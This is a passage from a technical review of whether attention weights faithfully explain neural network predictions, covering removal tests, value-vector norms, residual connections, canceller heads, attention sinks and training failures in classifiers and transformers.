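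In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax, in every layer and head. At the strongest setting, attention on such tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or in a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters. They showed signs of harm in a LLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, and in OPT-1.3B the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This extends the earlier finding that weights can change without much effect on the output from LSTM classifiers to models that generate text. However, the support is thin because the models are small, the LLaMA results rest on two random seeds each, and Dangal and Shakya did not confirm that attention had also shifted at the longer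 distances where they measured the predictions. The 2019 objection to hand-made weights also applies, since they altered the weights without retraining.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares a language model's attention when it obeys an instruction not to use a certain word with its attention when it uses the word anyway. Among the cases where the model was most inclined to produce the word, its attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Its attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These averages over many heads and layers could hide a difference in a few heads, but by themselves they would not have let an observer predict whether the model would follow the instruction.

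## Does removing the most attended inputs change the prediction most?

A more direct test of attention weights is to remove the most heavily weighted items from a trained network and see whether its prediction changes. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this with text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* The item with the largest weight usually had more effect than a random item, but removing it seldom changed the decision. Gradients were usually better than attention weights at finding a small group of items whose removal changed the decision.

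### Removing one item

Serrano and Smith removed items at the attention layer without changing the text. They ran the network normally, then set one item's weight to zero, divided the other weights by their sum so that they again added up to one, and ran the last layer on the new average. Without the division, the average would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Deleting "charming" from "dull but charming" was the same calculation, and it reversed the decision.

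This is a lenient test, because the weights only have to rank the hidden states correctly, not the words of the text.

The networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical and averaged words into sentences, then sentences into a document. In the hierarchical networks, Serrano and Smith removed whole sentences from the second average. They trained both designs with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that covers at most two neighbours on each side, and with no encoder, for a total of 24 networks.

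The table gives results, as percentages of test texts, for the hierarchical networks with a recurrent encoder. For each text, Serrano and Smith compared removing the sentence with the highest attention weight with removing another sentence chosen at random.

| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Only the top sentence flips the decision | Only the random sentence flips it | Both flip it | Neither flips it |
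|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was the removal of the top-weighted sentence three to nine times as often as the removal of the random one. But removing the top-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 85% of texts. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any of which would be enough to show, for example, that a question is about sports. They still found the result surprising for documents with so few sentences.

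They also used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the class probabilities changed overall. Removing the top-weighted item nearly always changed them more than removing the random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were nearly equal. However, even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

### Removing items until the decision flips

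If many items support a decision, a good ranking should at least put the necessary ones near the top. In their second experiment, Serrano and Smith removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, and counted the removals. The ideal benchmark would be the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding it means trying every combination. They instead compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of weight and gradient. The gradient here is the rate at which the probability of the predicted class rises with an item's attention weight, not with the input word.

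Ordering by weight often beat a random order but was clearly worse than ordering by gradient. For ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order changed the prediction with fewer removals than the weight order on more than half of the test texts. For all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. Ordering by the product of weight and gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than ordering by gradient alone.

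The gradient's advantage came from removing groups of items. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the single item with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the one with the highest weight. In every network, removing the item with the highest product of gradient and weight flipped more decisions than removing the highest-weighted item, so the weights contain useful information that the gradient lacks.

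The gradient probably succeeds partly because it has a sign. An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it. In "dull but charming", the weights rank "dull" second, but removing it makes the positive prediction more likely, which doesn't help flip the decision. The gradient ranks it last. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test counts only support for the predicted class, and that someone could reasonably call an item important because it pushes towards another class.

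In the networks that weigh every word and have a recurrent encoder, the decision often flipped only after a large fraction of the words had been removed, whatever the order of removal. An explanation that lists hundreds of words is not much use to a reader, even if it is correct. Decisions flipped much sooner with the convolutional encoder, and sooner still with no encoder, where ranking words by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the information from a few words over many hidden states. This fits the much higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder.

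A large effect at the attention layer does not necessarily come from the word at that position. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) reports only a weak relationship between words and the hidden states at the same positions in three text classification tasks. Sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, did not strengthen this relationship.

### How the answer depends on the task

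Serrano and Smith tested only single-text classification. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compared removing the most attended item with removing a random one on more tasks. For single texts, the two removals had similar effects even when the items' weights differed considerably. For paired texts and translation, removing the most attended item had substantially more effect.

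They also replaced all the learned weights at once, by giving every word the same weight or by shuffling the weights. The table shows some of their results for networks with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU.

| Task | Learned weights | Change with equal weights throughout training and testing | Change with equal weights only in testing | Change with shuffled weights in testing |
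|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, one text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News, one text | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SNLI, two texts | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions, two texts | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k, translation | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how the network computes a word's attention score. With a single text, the score depends only on the word's own hidden state, so they regard attention as a gate that controls how much of each hidden state passes through. With two texts, the score also depends on the second text, and in translation it depends on the words the network has produced so far. They conclude that the weights reflect the network's reasoning for paired texts but not for single ones.

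The large drops in accuracy for paired texts are weaker evidence than they seem that a network relies on the words it weights most. In these networks, the second text reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, so making the weights equal cuts it off. Accuracy on SNLI then falls to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels. This shows that the weights carry essential information about the second text, but not that the network relies on the highest-weighted words of the first text. Removing one item is a better test because the second text can still affect the remaining weights. Calling attention a gate doesn't settle the question for single texts either, since a closed gate also blocks an input.

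In a small study, the learned weights looked plausible to human judges on two tasks, but accuracy depended heavily on them in only one. The judges found the three highest-weighted words relevant to the prediction for 84% of IMDB reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy from 91% to 84% on the reviews and from 98% to 24% on the questions.

The difference between single and paired texts did not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in successive layers of BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, performance fell substantially on single texts too. Shuffling the attention weights in a transformer affects how the model builds its representations, as well as how it averages them at the end.

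### A more favourable result from information theory

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked whether the hidden states with the largest attention weights carry the most information about the output. They measured this information using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

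They collected the highest-weighted hidden state from every test text, then the second-highest from every text, and so on. For each rank, they grouped similar hidden states into clusters and estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the output. They then compared the order of the average weights with the order of these estimates, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts disagreements among large weights more heavily.

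Tau averaged 0.80 across datasets and encoders for additive attention, but only 0.45 for the dot-product attention that transformers use. It reached 0.92 for additive attention with an LSTM encoder. Agreement was lower for question answering and SNLI, the paired tasks on which Vashishth and colleagues thought the weights were most meaningful. Agreement was also poor when the weights were nearly equal, so a small difference in weight is weak evidence of a difference in information.

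When Wen and colleagues trained the network with fixed attention scores instead of learned ones, tau fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 1.70. Tau barely changed when they trained adversaries of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter had used, and the largest drop was 0.09.

These numbers are much higher than the correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments, but they measure something different. Wen and colleagues pooled hidden states across the whole test set, so a tau of 0.92 does not mean that the weights correctly rank the words within any particular review. Several hidden states may also contain the same information, so one can be informative without being necessary. The result supports the view that additive attention tends to find informative hidden states, and it is consistent with the finding that removing one of them usually leaves the decision unchanged.

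### When removal makes the input strange

In removal tests generally, as in leave-one-out, part of the effect may come from the input being unusual, or "out of distribution", rather than from the missing word. Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights to reduce this problem, but other ways of removing words are cruder.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compares several ways of removing inputs on Google's language model Gemma. Erasing important tokens, replacing them with a neutral symbol, and blocking attention to them all often produced inputs that were out of distribution for the instruction-tuned model. When a second model rewrote the text with other words, the results stayed in distribution. However, a rewrite adds new content, so it measures the effect of replacing the tokens rather than removing them.

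Removal scores can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can receive very different faithfulness scores. In one film review, an attribution method ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and masking them reduced the network's confidence to its minimum without changing the predicted class. A test based on when the class changes would give this ranking the worst possible score, even though the right words were at the top.

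One remedy is to remove the supposedly important words from the training data as well and retrain the network. Hooker and colleagues introduced this method for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts it to text. If the ranking is good, a network retrained without the top 10% of words should do worse than one retrained without a random 10%. The retrained network has been trained on texts with missing words, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) objects that it is a different network, so the result no longer describes the model in use. Redundant words can also make up for the missing ones, as the second thermometer did.

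Deletion tests remain common despite these objections. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces the sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the most important, and tracks the probability of the original output. This can leave a run of end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of the prompt, which makes it unlike ordinary text.

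### Scores that predict the effects of familiar changes

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, propose two conditions for a faithful importance score. The first is agreement: the scores must predict what happens when someone changes the input. If Δℓ is the actual change in the score that the model gives to an output token, and Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the importance scores alone, then

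|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

must hold for a specified family of changes, where ξ is the error one is willing to accept. The other condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on inputs changed in this way, or that its training explicitly prepared it for them.

Agreement resembles an older measure called infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits to Yeh and colleagues. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output, taken over input changes that the user chooses. Madsen and colleagues restrict that choice because accurate predictions about strange inputs would be little evidence of how a model handles normal ones.

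The language model Steerling-8B meets the validity condition through a change in its training. It learns to restore text in which a mask symbol has replaced a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, so the mask becomes a familiar sign that information is missing. A token's importance is the drop in the output's score when the mask replaces it.

An attention weight alone does not meet the agreement condition, because a weight of 0.6 doesn't specify how much the output will change or in which direction. Meeting the condition would require a rule that converts weights into predicted changes. The rule that a larger weight means a larger effect would be right about most of Serrano and Smith's comparisons between the top item and a random one, but it would not predict that so many of the effects are close to zero.

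Even when the two conditions are met, the choice of changes matters. Importance scores computed by masking one token at a time automatically agree with the effects of masking single tokens, so only larger changes can test them. If a review contains the word "terrible" twice, for example, masking either copy may have almost no effect while masking both reverses the prediction, and adding the two scores would miss this. A language model can also fill in missing information from memory. In tests on Wikipedia biographies, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) attributes the limited effect of removing sentences to this ability. Training a model on masked inputs makes them less unfamiliar to it but does not eliminate redundancy.

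### Keeping the amount of information equal

Even with a familiar kind of removal, a comparison can be unfair if one method removes more words than another. Huang and Chan (2026) found this flaw in a pair of widely applicable tests from 2024, as they report in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The sufficiency test keeps each token with a probability equal to its importance score, blanks out the rest, and measures how well the model preserves its original output. The comprehensiveness test instead removes each token with that probability and measures how much the output changes.

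A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test. On IMDB reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention weights kept 17. Random scores ranked above attention weights on the test, with a sufficiency of 0.132 compared with 0.052.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a target π. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average 0.5, and squaring them lowers the average to 0.36 without changing their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. Higher is better in both halves of the table. The results are averaged over five datasets and use raw attention from a single layer, which is the last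 one in the smaller models.

| Model | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.493 | 0.427 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.461 | 0.365 | 0.507 | 0.499 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.619 | 0.510 | 0.416 | 0.377 |

With the amount of text held equal, attention is clearly better than random at identifying words that preserve the output. In the largest model, it had the best average sufficiency of all the methods. In the smaller models, it did little better than random on comprehensiveness, though one dataset of yes-or-no questions accounts for the poor average in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Without that dataset, attention would average 0.57, compared with 0.50 for random scores.

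Huang and Chan's own method had the best average comprehensiveness in all three models. It combines attention with gradients, much like the product that worked well for Serrano and Smith. Huang and Chan chose how many layers the method used separately for each dataset and model based on its results, which gave it an advantage. Their perturbations also still blank out token embeddings, so they control how much text remains but don't make it natural.

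Attention did better under ordinary deletion. Huang and Chan removed 5% of the tokens at a time in three classification tasks and measured how often the decision flipped. On Mistral, attention scored 0.302, the highest of any method, compared with 0.259 for plain gradients and 0.238 for a random order. Serrano and Smith found the opposite, but they used gradients for the attention weights, while Huang and Chan used gradients for the input tokens.

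Removing a token from a transformer's input also changes the attention weights on all the other tokens, so the prediction can change because the token's content is gone or because attention has shifted. To separate these effects, Huang and Chan repeated their tests with the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. Three gradient-based methods then had higher average sufficiency than raw attention in both smaller models, by 0.006 to 0.015. Huang and Chan took this as a sign that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output.

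## Why can a weight be large where the influence is small?

Removal tests have repeatedly found words with large weights that can be removed with little effect on the output. Attention multiplies each weight by a vector and sums the results, so a word's influence also depends on the length and direction of its vector. In a transformer, a good deal of information also bypasses this sum.

### The size of the value

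If two inputs have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 9, each contributes 0.9 to the sum of 1.8, although one weight is nine times the other. Two inputs that each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1.8 give the same contributions and the same sum. Later layers receive only the sum, so they process both cases identically.

In a real network the values are vectors, and their length, or norm, plays the part of the 1 and the 9. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these norms in BERT. Each head of a transformer multiplies a token's value vector by an output matrix before adding it to the sum. If f(xⱼ) is the result for token j, the size of the token's contribution is

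‖aⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Across 992 Wikipedia passages and the model's 144 heads, the standard deviation of the norms of the vectors that the weights multiply averaged 22% of their mean within a head, so for most tokens the weight is a fair guide to the size of the contribution. In one head, though, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The two measures differ most for tokens with little content. BERT's input contains a special token at the start and a separator after each passage, and earlier studies had found surprisingly large weights on these tokens and on punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those weights tend to have small norms. Spearman's rho between weight and norm was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The small norms largely offset the large weights, so these tokens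 contributed little.

BERT also discounts common words in a way that a heat-map of weights does not show. Rarer words had longer vectors, with a rho of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's norm, but frequency had almost no relationship with the weights (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested translation, where the weights had first looked like word alignments. For a German-to-English transformer, they matched each English word with the German word that had either the largest weight or the largest contribution. They then measured the alignment error rate, which is 0 when the matches agree perfectly with a reference alignment. When they used the English word the decoder had just received, the error in the best layer was 29.8 for weights and 25.0 for contributions. When they used the word it was about to produce, the errors were 47.7 and 41.4. GIZA++, a standard alignment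 program, scored 21.0. Like the earlier translation plots, these results are better evidence for plausibility than for faithfulness.

### Removal depends on the other items

A contribution is not a removal effect either. If someone takes out item i and divides the remaining weights by their sum, as Serrano and Smith did, the new average is (z − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ). Subtracting the old average gives the change:

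z′ − z = aᵢ (z − vᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

Suppose two items have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 1 and 9. Each contributes 0.9 to the weighted average z, which is 1.8. Removing the first item raises z by 0.9 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 7.2, to 9. Removing the second lowers it by 0.1 × 7.2 / 0.9 = 0.8, to 1. The first change is nine times as large as the second, even though the items contribute equally. If both items instead have weights of 0.5 and values of 1.8, each still contributes 0.9, but removing either one leaves z unchanged.

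Removing an item whose value equals the weighted average leaves that average unchanged, whatever the item's weight. For example, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on values of 5, 0 and 10 give an average of 5. Removing the first item leaves the average at 5, while removing either of the others shifts it by 0.56. The texts that Serrano and Smith describe, in which several sentences give similar evidence, are close to this case.

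The same comparison with the average appears in gradients. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived exact gradients for a text classifier with one attention layer. With a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to the vector for word t is

aₜ Wᵥᵀw + aₜ [w · (vₜ − z)] Wₖᵀq / √d

w holds the parameters of the final layer, Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the value and key vectors, q is the query, and d is the length of the keys. The part before the plus sign is the word's effect through its value. The rest is its effect through its own attention weight, which matters only if the word's value differs from the average in a direction that the final layer uses. Jain and Wallace's gradients leave out this second effect.

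Both parts of the formula contain aₜ, so attention weights and gradients should correlate to some extent in shallow networks. But the attention weights don't include w. If w · vₜ is zero, the final layer discards what the word contributed, however large aₜ is.

Lopardo and colleagues made the same comparison with LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts without repeated words and a classifier with one head, the coefficient that LIME gives a word is approximately

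(3/2) w · (aₜvₜ − aₕvₕ)

where aₕ and vₕ are the weight and value of the placeholder in the same position. LIME therefore measures the word against the placeholder, and a poor choice of placeholder can hide a word that matters.

Lopardo and colleagues compared attention weights with other explanation methods on a film review. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the product of gradient and input showed that the word counted against a positive rating. Only the attention weights ranked "popular" highest. The researchers conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights do. Their formulas show what the weights omit, but not that LIME or a gradient is right about a particular prediction. The classifier they studied also lacks the depth and residual connections of an ordinary transformer.

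### Many weights, one output

If both values are 1.8, their weighted average is 1.8 whatever the weights are. A simple count showed that many sets of weights lead to the same yes-or-no prediction in the LSTM classifiers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved a stronger result about single attention heads, whose output is a whole vector.

A value vector in BERT has 64 entries. A change in the attention weights leaves the head's output the same if it satisfies one equation for each entry, plus one more to keep the weights summing to one. For a text of n tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least n − 65 independent directions without affecting the output, which is at least 63 directions for 128 tokens and 447 for 512. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive, though the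 step may have to be tiny if nearly all the weight is on one token.

Brunner and colleagues subtracted the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and called the remainder effective attention. It is identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. On longer texts, the two correlated less as length increased. Effective attention also lacks the large peak on separator tokens that ordinary attention shows in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring norms.

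The proof takes the weights as given, but a network has to compute them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) finds that identifiability then depends heavily on the length of the key vectors. Some of the alternative weights may be ones the head could never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter made a similar objection to weights that an optimiser had set directly. Effective attention is also awkward to read as a heat-map, because its entries can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that remains a probability distribution.

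The result means that part of a head's attention pattern may have no effect on the head's output, but it doesn't establish that any particular highlighted token is unimportant.

### Tokens that contain their neighbours

From the second layer on, the vector at a word's position already mixes information from several words. Bahdanau and colleagues had noted this about recurrent networks, and Brunner and colleagues measured it in BERT. For each vector inside the network, they computed the gradient with respect to every input token, then divided the size of each gradient by the sum of all the sizes to get each token's share.

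| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a token in the vector at its own position | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

So in the last layer, a large weight on a position is mostly a weight on information from other words. If an experimenter deletes the word at that position, much of the information the head was using may remain at other positions.

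The mixing is less damaging than it looks from the shares. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token only 1.7%. The nearest neighbours contributed most on average, so a heat-map will often highlight roughly the right part of a sentence. A simple linear function could also use a token's last-layer vector to pick out the original token from those in the same text 93% of the time. Brunner and colleagues consider it an open question how tokens can mix so strongly and still be identifiable. They calculated the shares from gradients, which measure sensitivity, so the shares are not literally proportions of content.

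### Routes around attention

A transformer layer adds the output of its heads to the vector that was already there. This is the residual connection:

new vector = LN(attention output + old vector)

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the result. The old vector passes through regardless of the attention weights. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of the new vector comes from other tokens. The table gives the average percentage, calculated by five methods, for BERT and a related model, RoBERTa.

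| What the calculation includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Norms of the weighted vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Norms, with the residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from other tokens when everything in the attention block is counted, although the weights alone would put the share at nearly all of it. The vectors on the residual connection are much longer than those the heads produce, and layer normalisation shrinks the heads' share further. In BERT, the share from other tokens ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers. It averaged 37% in the smallest version and 15% in the large one, so a single layer seems to mix tokens less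 in models with more layers.

Kobayashi and colleagues think this explains why other researchers could discard learned attention patterns without losing much accuracy. But their calculation leaves out each layer's feed-forward network, and a short vector can still be decisive if it points in a direction that later layers use.

A little mixing in each layer can add up to strong mixing overall. If a token kept 81% of its vector in each of 12 layers, about 8% would remain at the end, close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues measured. The match is partly luck, since their gradients already give a share of only 31% after the first layer, rather than 81%.

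The residual connection does not carry information from one position to another. If the classifier's prediction is computed from the start token, all its information about the other words must have arrived through attention in some layer. A heat-map from any single layer can still greatly exaggerate how much information moved between positions in that layer.

### Heads that lower the score of the right answer

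A word can receive attention and still count against the prediction, as "dull" did in the film review. In a transformer, different heads can also have opposite effects. If two heads each put a weight of 0.9 on the same word, and one adds 2 to an answer's score while the other subtracts 2, the averaged heat-map shows 0.9 for a word with no net effect on that score.

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found such opposition in three small language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. For example, a pair might be A if its sum is above 7. Wang tested each model on two families of rules, giving six combinations of model and task.

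Wang compared prompts with the same final pair but different rules in the examples, and measured how each head's direct contribution moved the answer. Heads that moved it towards the correct label are "writers", and heads that moved it away are "cancellers". There were 54 writers and 27 cancellers over the six combinations, counting a head once for each task. Wang then set the output of each group to zero on 500 new prompts per combination.

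| Model and rule family | Accuracy with all heads | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million, comparison rules | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| 1 billion, comparison rules | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| 1.4 billion, comparison rules | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| 410 million, remainder rules | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| 1 billion, remainder rules | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
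| 1.4 billion, remainder rules | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

Removing the cancellers improved accuracy in every row. In the first row, the two groups almost exactly offset each other. Removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Someone who had only tested removing all 14 heads together would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

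The attention weights were a poor guide to where the cancellers' effect came from. Cancellers put less weight than writers on the labels in the examples and more on the commas and spaces. Yet for 20 of the 27 cancellers, the content of the examples and the final pair contributed more than the formatting and the start token. Wang also took the strongest canceller in each combination, kept its weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among positions. This removed 52 to 83% of its negative contribution, so the effect depended on which values the weights multiplied.

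A head's role can change with the task. One group of cancellers from the number tasks supported the correct answer when the model had to supply antonyms. Suppression can also be useful. Wang cites earlier work on heads that lower the probability of a word from the context when earlier parts of the model predict it too strongly. In those heads, a large weight on a word makes the model less likely to repeat it.

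The gains in accuracy call for some caution because the models were not good at these tasks to begin with, and the results depend on how one removes a head. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +7.4 points. Replacing the writers' outputs in the same way improved accuracy on the remainder rules but still lowered the correct label's average log-probability advantage.

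### Attention sinks

In many language models, the largest attention weights fall on a token that gives no information about the prompt. A token that receives much of the attention but carries little meaning is called an attention sink. It is usually the first token, often a marker that the software places at the start of every text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to this marker in the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. The model's sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token is above a threshold (usually 0.3), is also about 80%.

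Sinks form partly because softmax weights must sum to one. A head with nothing useful to add cannot give every token a weight of zero, but it can put its weight on a token with a very short value vector and add almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B. The head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The separator tokens in BERT, which have large weights and short vectors, seem to serve the same purpose.

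The first position suits this role because, in these models, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, every later token can therefore attend to the first one, but the first token receives no information from the others through attention.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the model as a whole, by preventing too much mixing. Over many layers and long texts, repeated averaging can make the vectors of different tokens nearly identical. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change in token i can affect the final vector of token j:

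sensitivity ≤ Cᴸ × (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of the weights along the path)

L is the number of layers and C is a constant of the network. The weights are summed over heads, with an allowance for the residual connection. Weight on the sink leaves less for other paths, so changes spread less. The derivation leaves out how changing a token would alter the attention weights themselves.

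Barbero and colleagues changed a single word, for example from "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through the layers of Gemma 7B. The change affected the other tokens' vectors much more when the start marker was missing. They also report stronger sinks in the larger models of the Llama 3.1 family and, among models they trained themselves, in those trained on longer texts, as the argument predicts.

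These results complicate the idea that a sink has little influence. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.8 and a value of zero, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.2 and have a weighted average value of m. The output is then 0.2m. Removing the sink and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives m, which is five times as large. The sink adds nothing to the output, but the model depends on it to keep the head's output small. A removal test would therefore rank the sink as very important, although it contains no information about the prompt. This is a problem for anyone who uses attention to trace an answer to particular documents.

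Some sinks change position, and some may carry information. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes language models that generate text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens over several steps. Their sinks move and often fall on masks or white space, and they too have the smallest norms. Giving these models one fixed sink token improved their performance. In models that process both images and text, sinks also form on image patches with little information, according to *BOS Summary* (2026). It cites an analysis arguing that these sinks encode global information and affect the generated text.

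If a head needs a sink only because it cannot switch itself off, a gating weight on its output should make the sink unnecessary. A paper on gated attention, cited in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), describes the design in its title as "attention-sink-free".

### When training does not need the right weights

The causes so far concern how a trained network uses its weights, but training can also produce accurate networks that give large weights to the wrong inputs. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies this with artificial data in which the relevant input is known. Each example contains several segments, of which only one, the foreground, determines the label. The rest are background. A "focus" network scores each segment, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classifier receives the weighted average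 of the segments. The training data includes the labels but doesn't identify the foreground.

They measure interpretability as the share of examples in which the foreground segment gets the highest score. They trained networks on 200 examples of nine segments each and found three ways an accurate network can do badly on this measure.

In one experiment with three classes, the network learned to give the foreground a high score for two classes and a low score for the third. It classified every example correctly but picked out the foreground in only about 67% of them. Training did not find a simple solution that existed and would have classified every example correctly while always picking out the foreground. The classifier could presumably recognise the third class by the absence of the other two. For that class, removing the most heavily weighted segment would probably change little, because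 a similar background segment would take its place.

Another network reached the same two figures for a different reason. Its focus network was linear, and no linear function could separate the foreground from the background in those data. The focus network therefore misplaced its weights, and the classifier compensated for the error.

The last failure occurs when the classifier is too capable. With nine equal weights, the average still contains one ninth of the foreground segment, which can be enough for a flexible classifier to tell the classes apart. Pandey and colleagues trained a linear focus network with a two-layer classifier on six classes. The classifier learned to separate the classes before the focus network had learned to find the foreground. Once a network makes few errors, further training changes the weights little, so they can stay wrong. The trained focus network gave more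 weight to background segments for three of the six classes, although a good linear solution was available.

These two-dimensional examples prove that such failures can occur, but they were chosen to make the failures visible, so they don't show how common the failures are. Pandey and colleagues also tested an image-captioning model on photographs with marked objects. When the model produced a word for an object, they compared its attention over 196 image patches with the object's location. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the attention scored 0.54, and 20 patches chosen at random scored 0.24. When they kept only the 20 patches with the highest attention, a fairer comparison, the score was 0.43. Ordinary training, without any information about location, had therefore led the model to attend to roughly the right place, though far from perfectly.

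### Which causes apply to a gate over whole sources

A gate over sources is simpler than a transformer because it usually computes one set of weights, near the end of the network, over a few vectors from separate encoders. As a result, only some of the causes of a large weight with little influence apply to it.

| Cause | Does it apply to a single gate? |
|---|---|
| Scale | Yes, unless the network forces the sources' vectors to have equal length |
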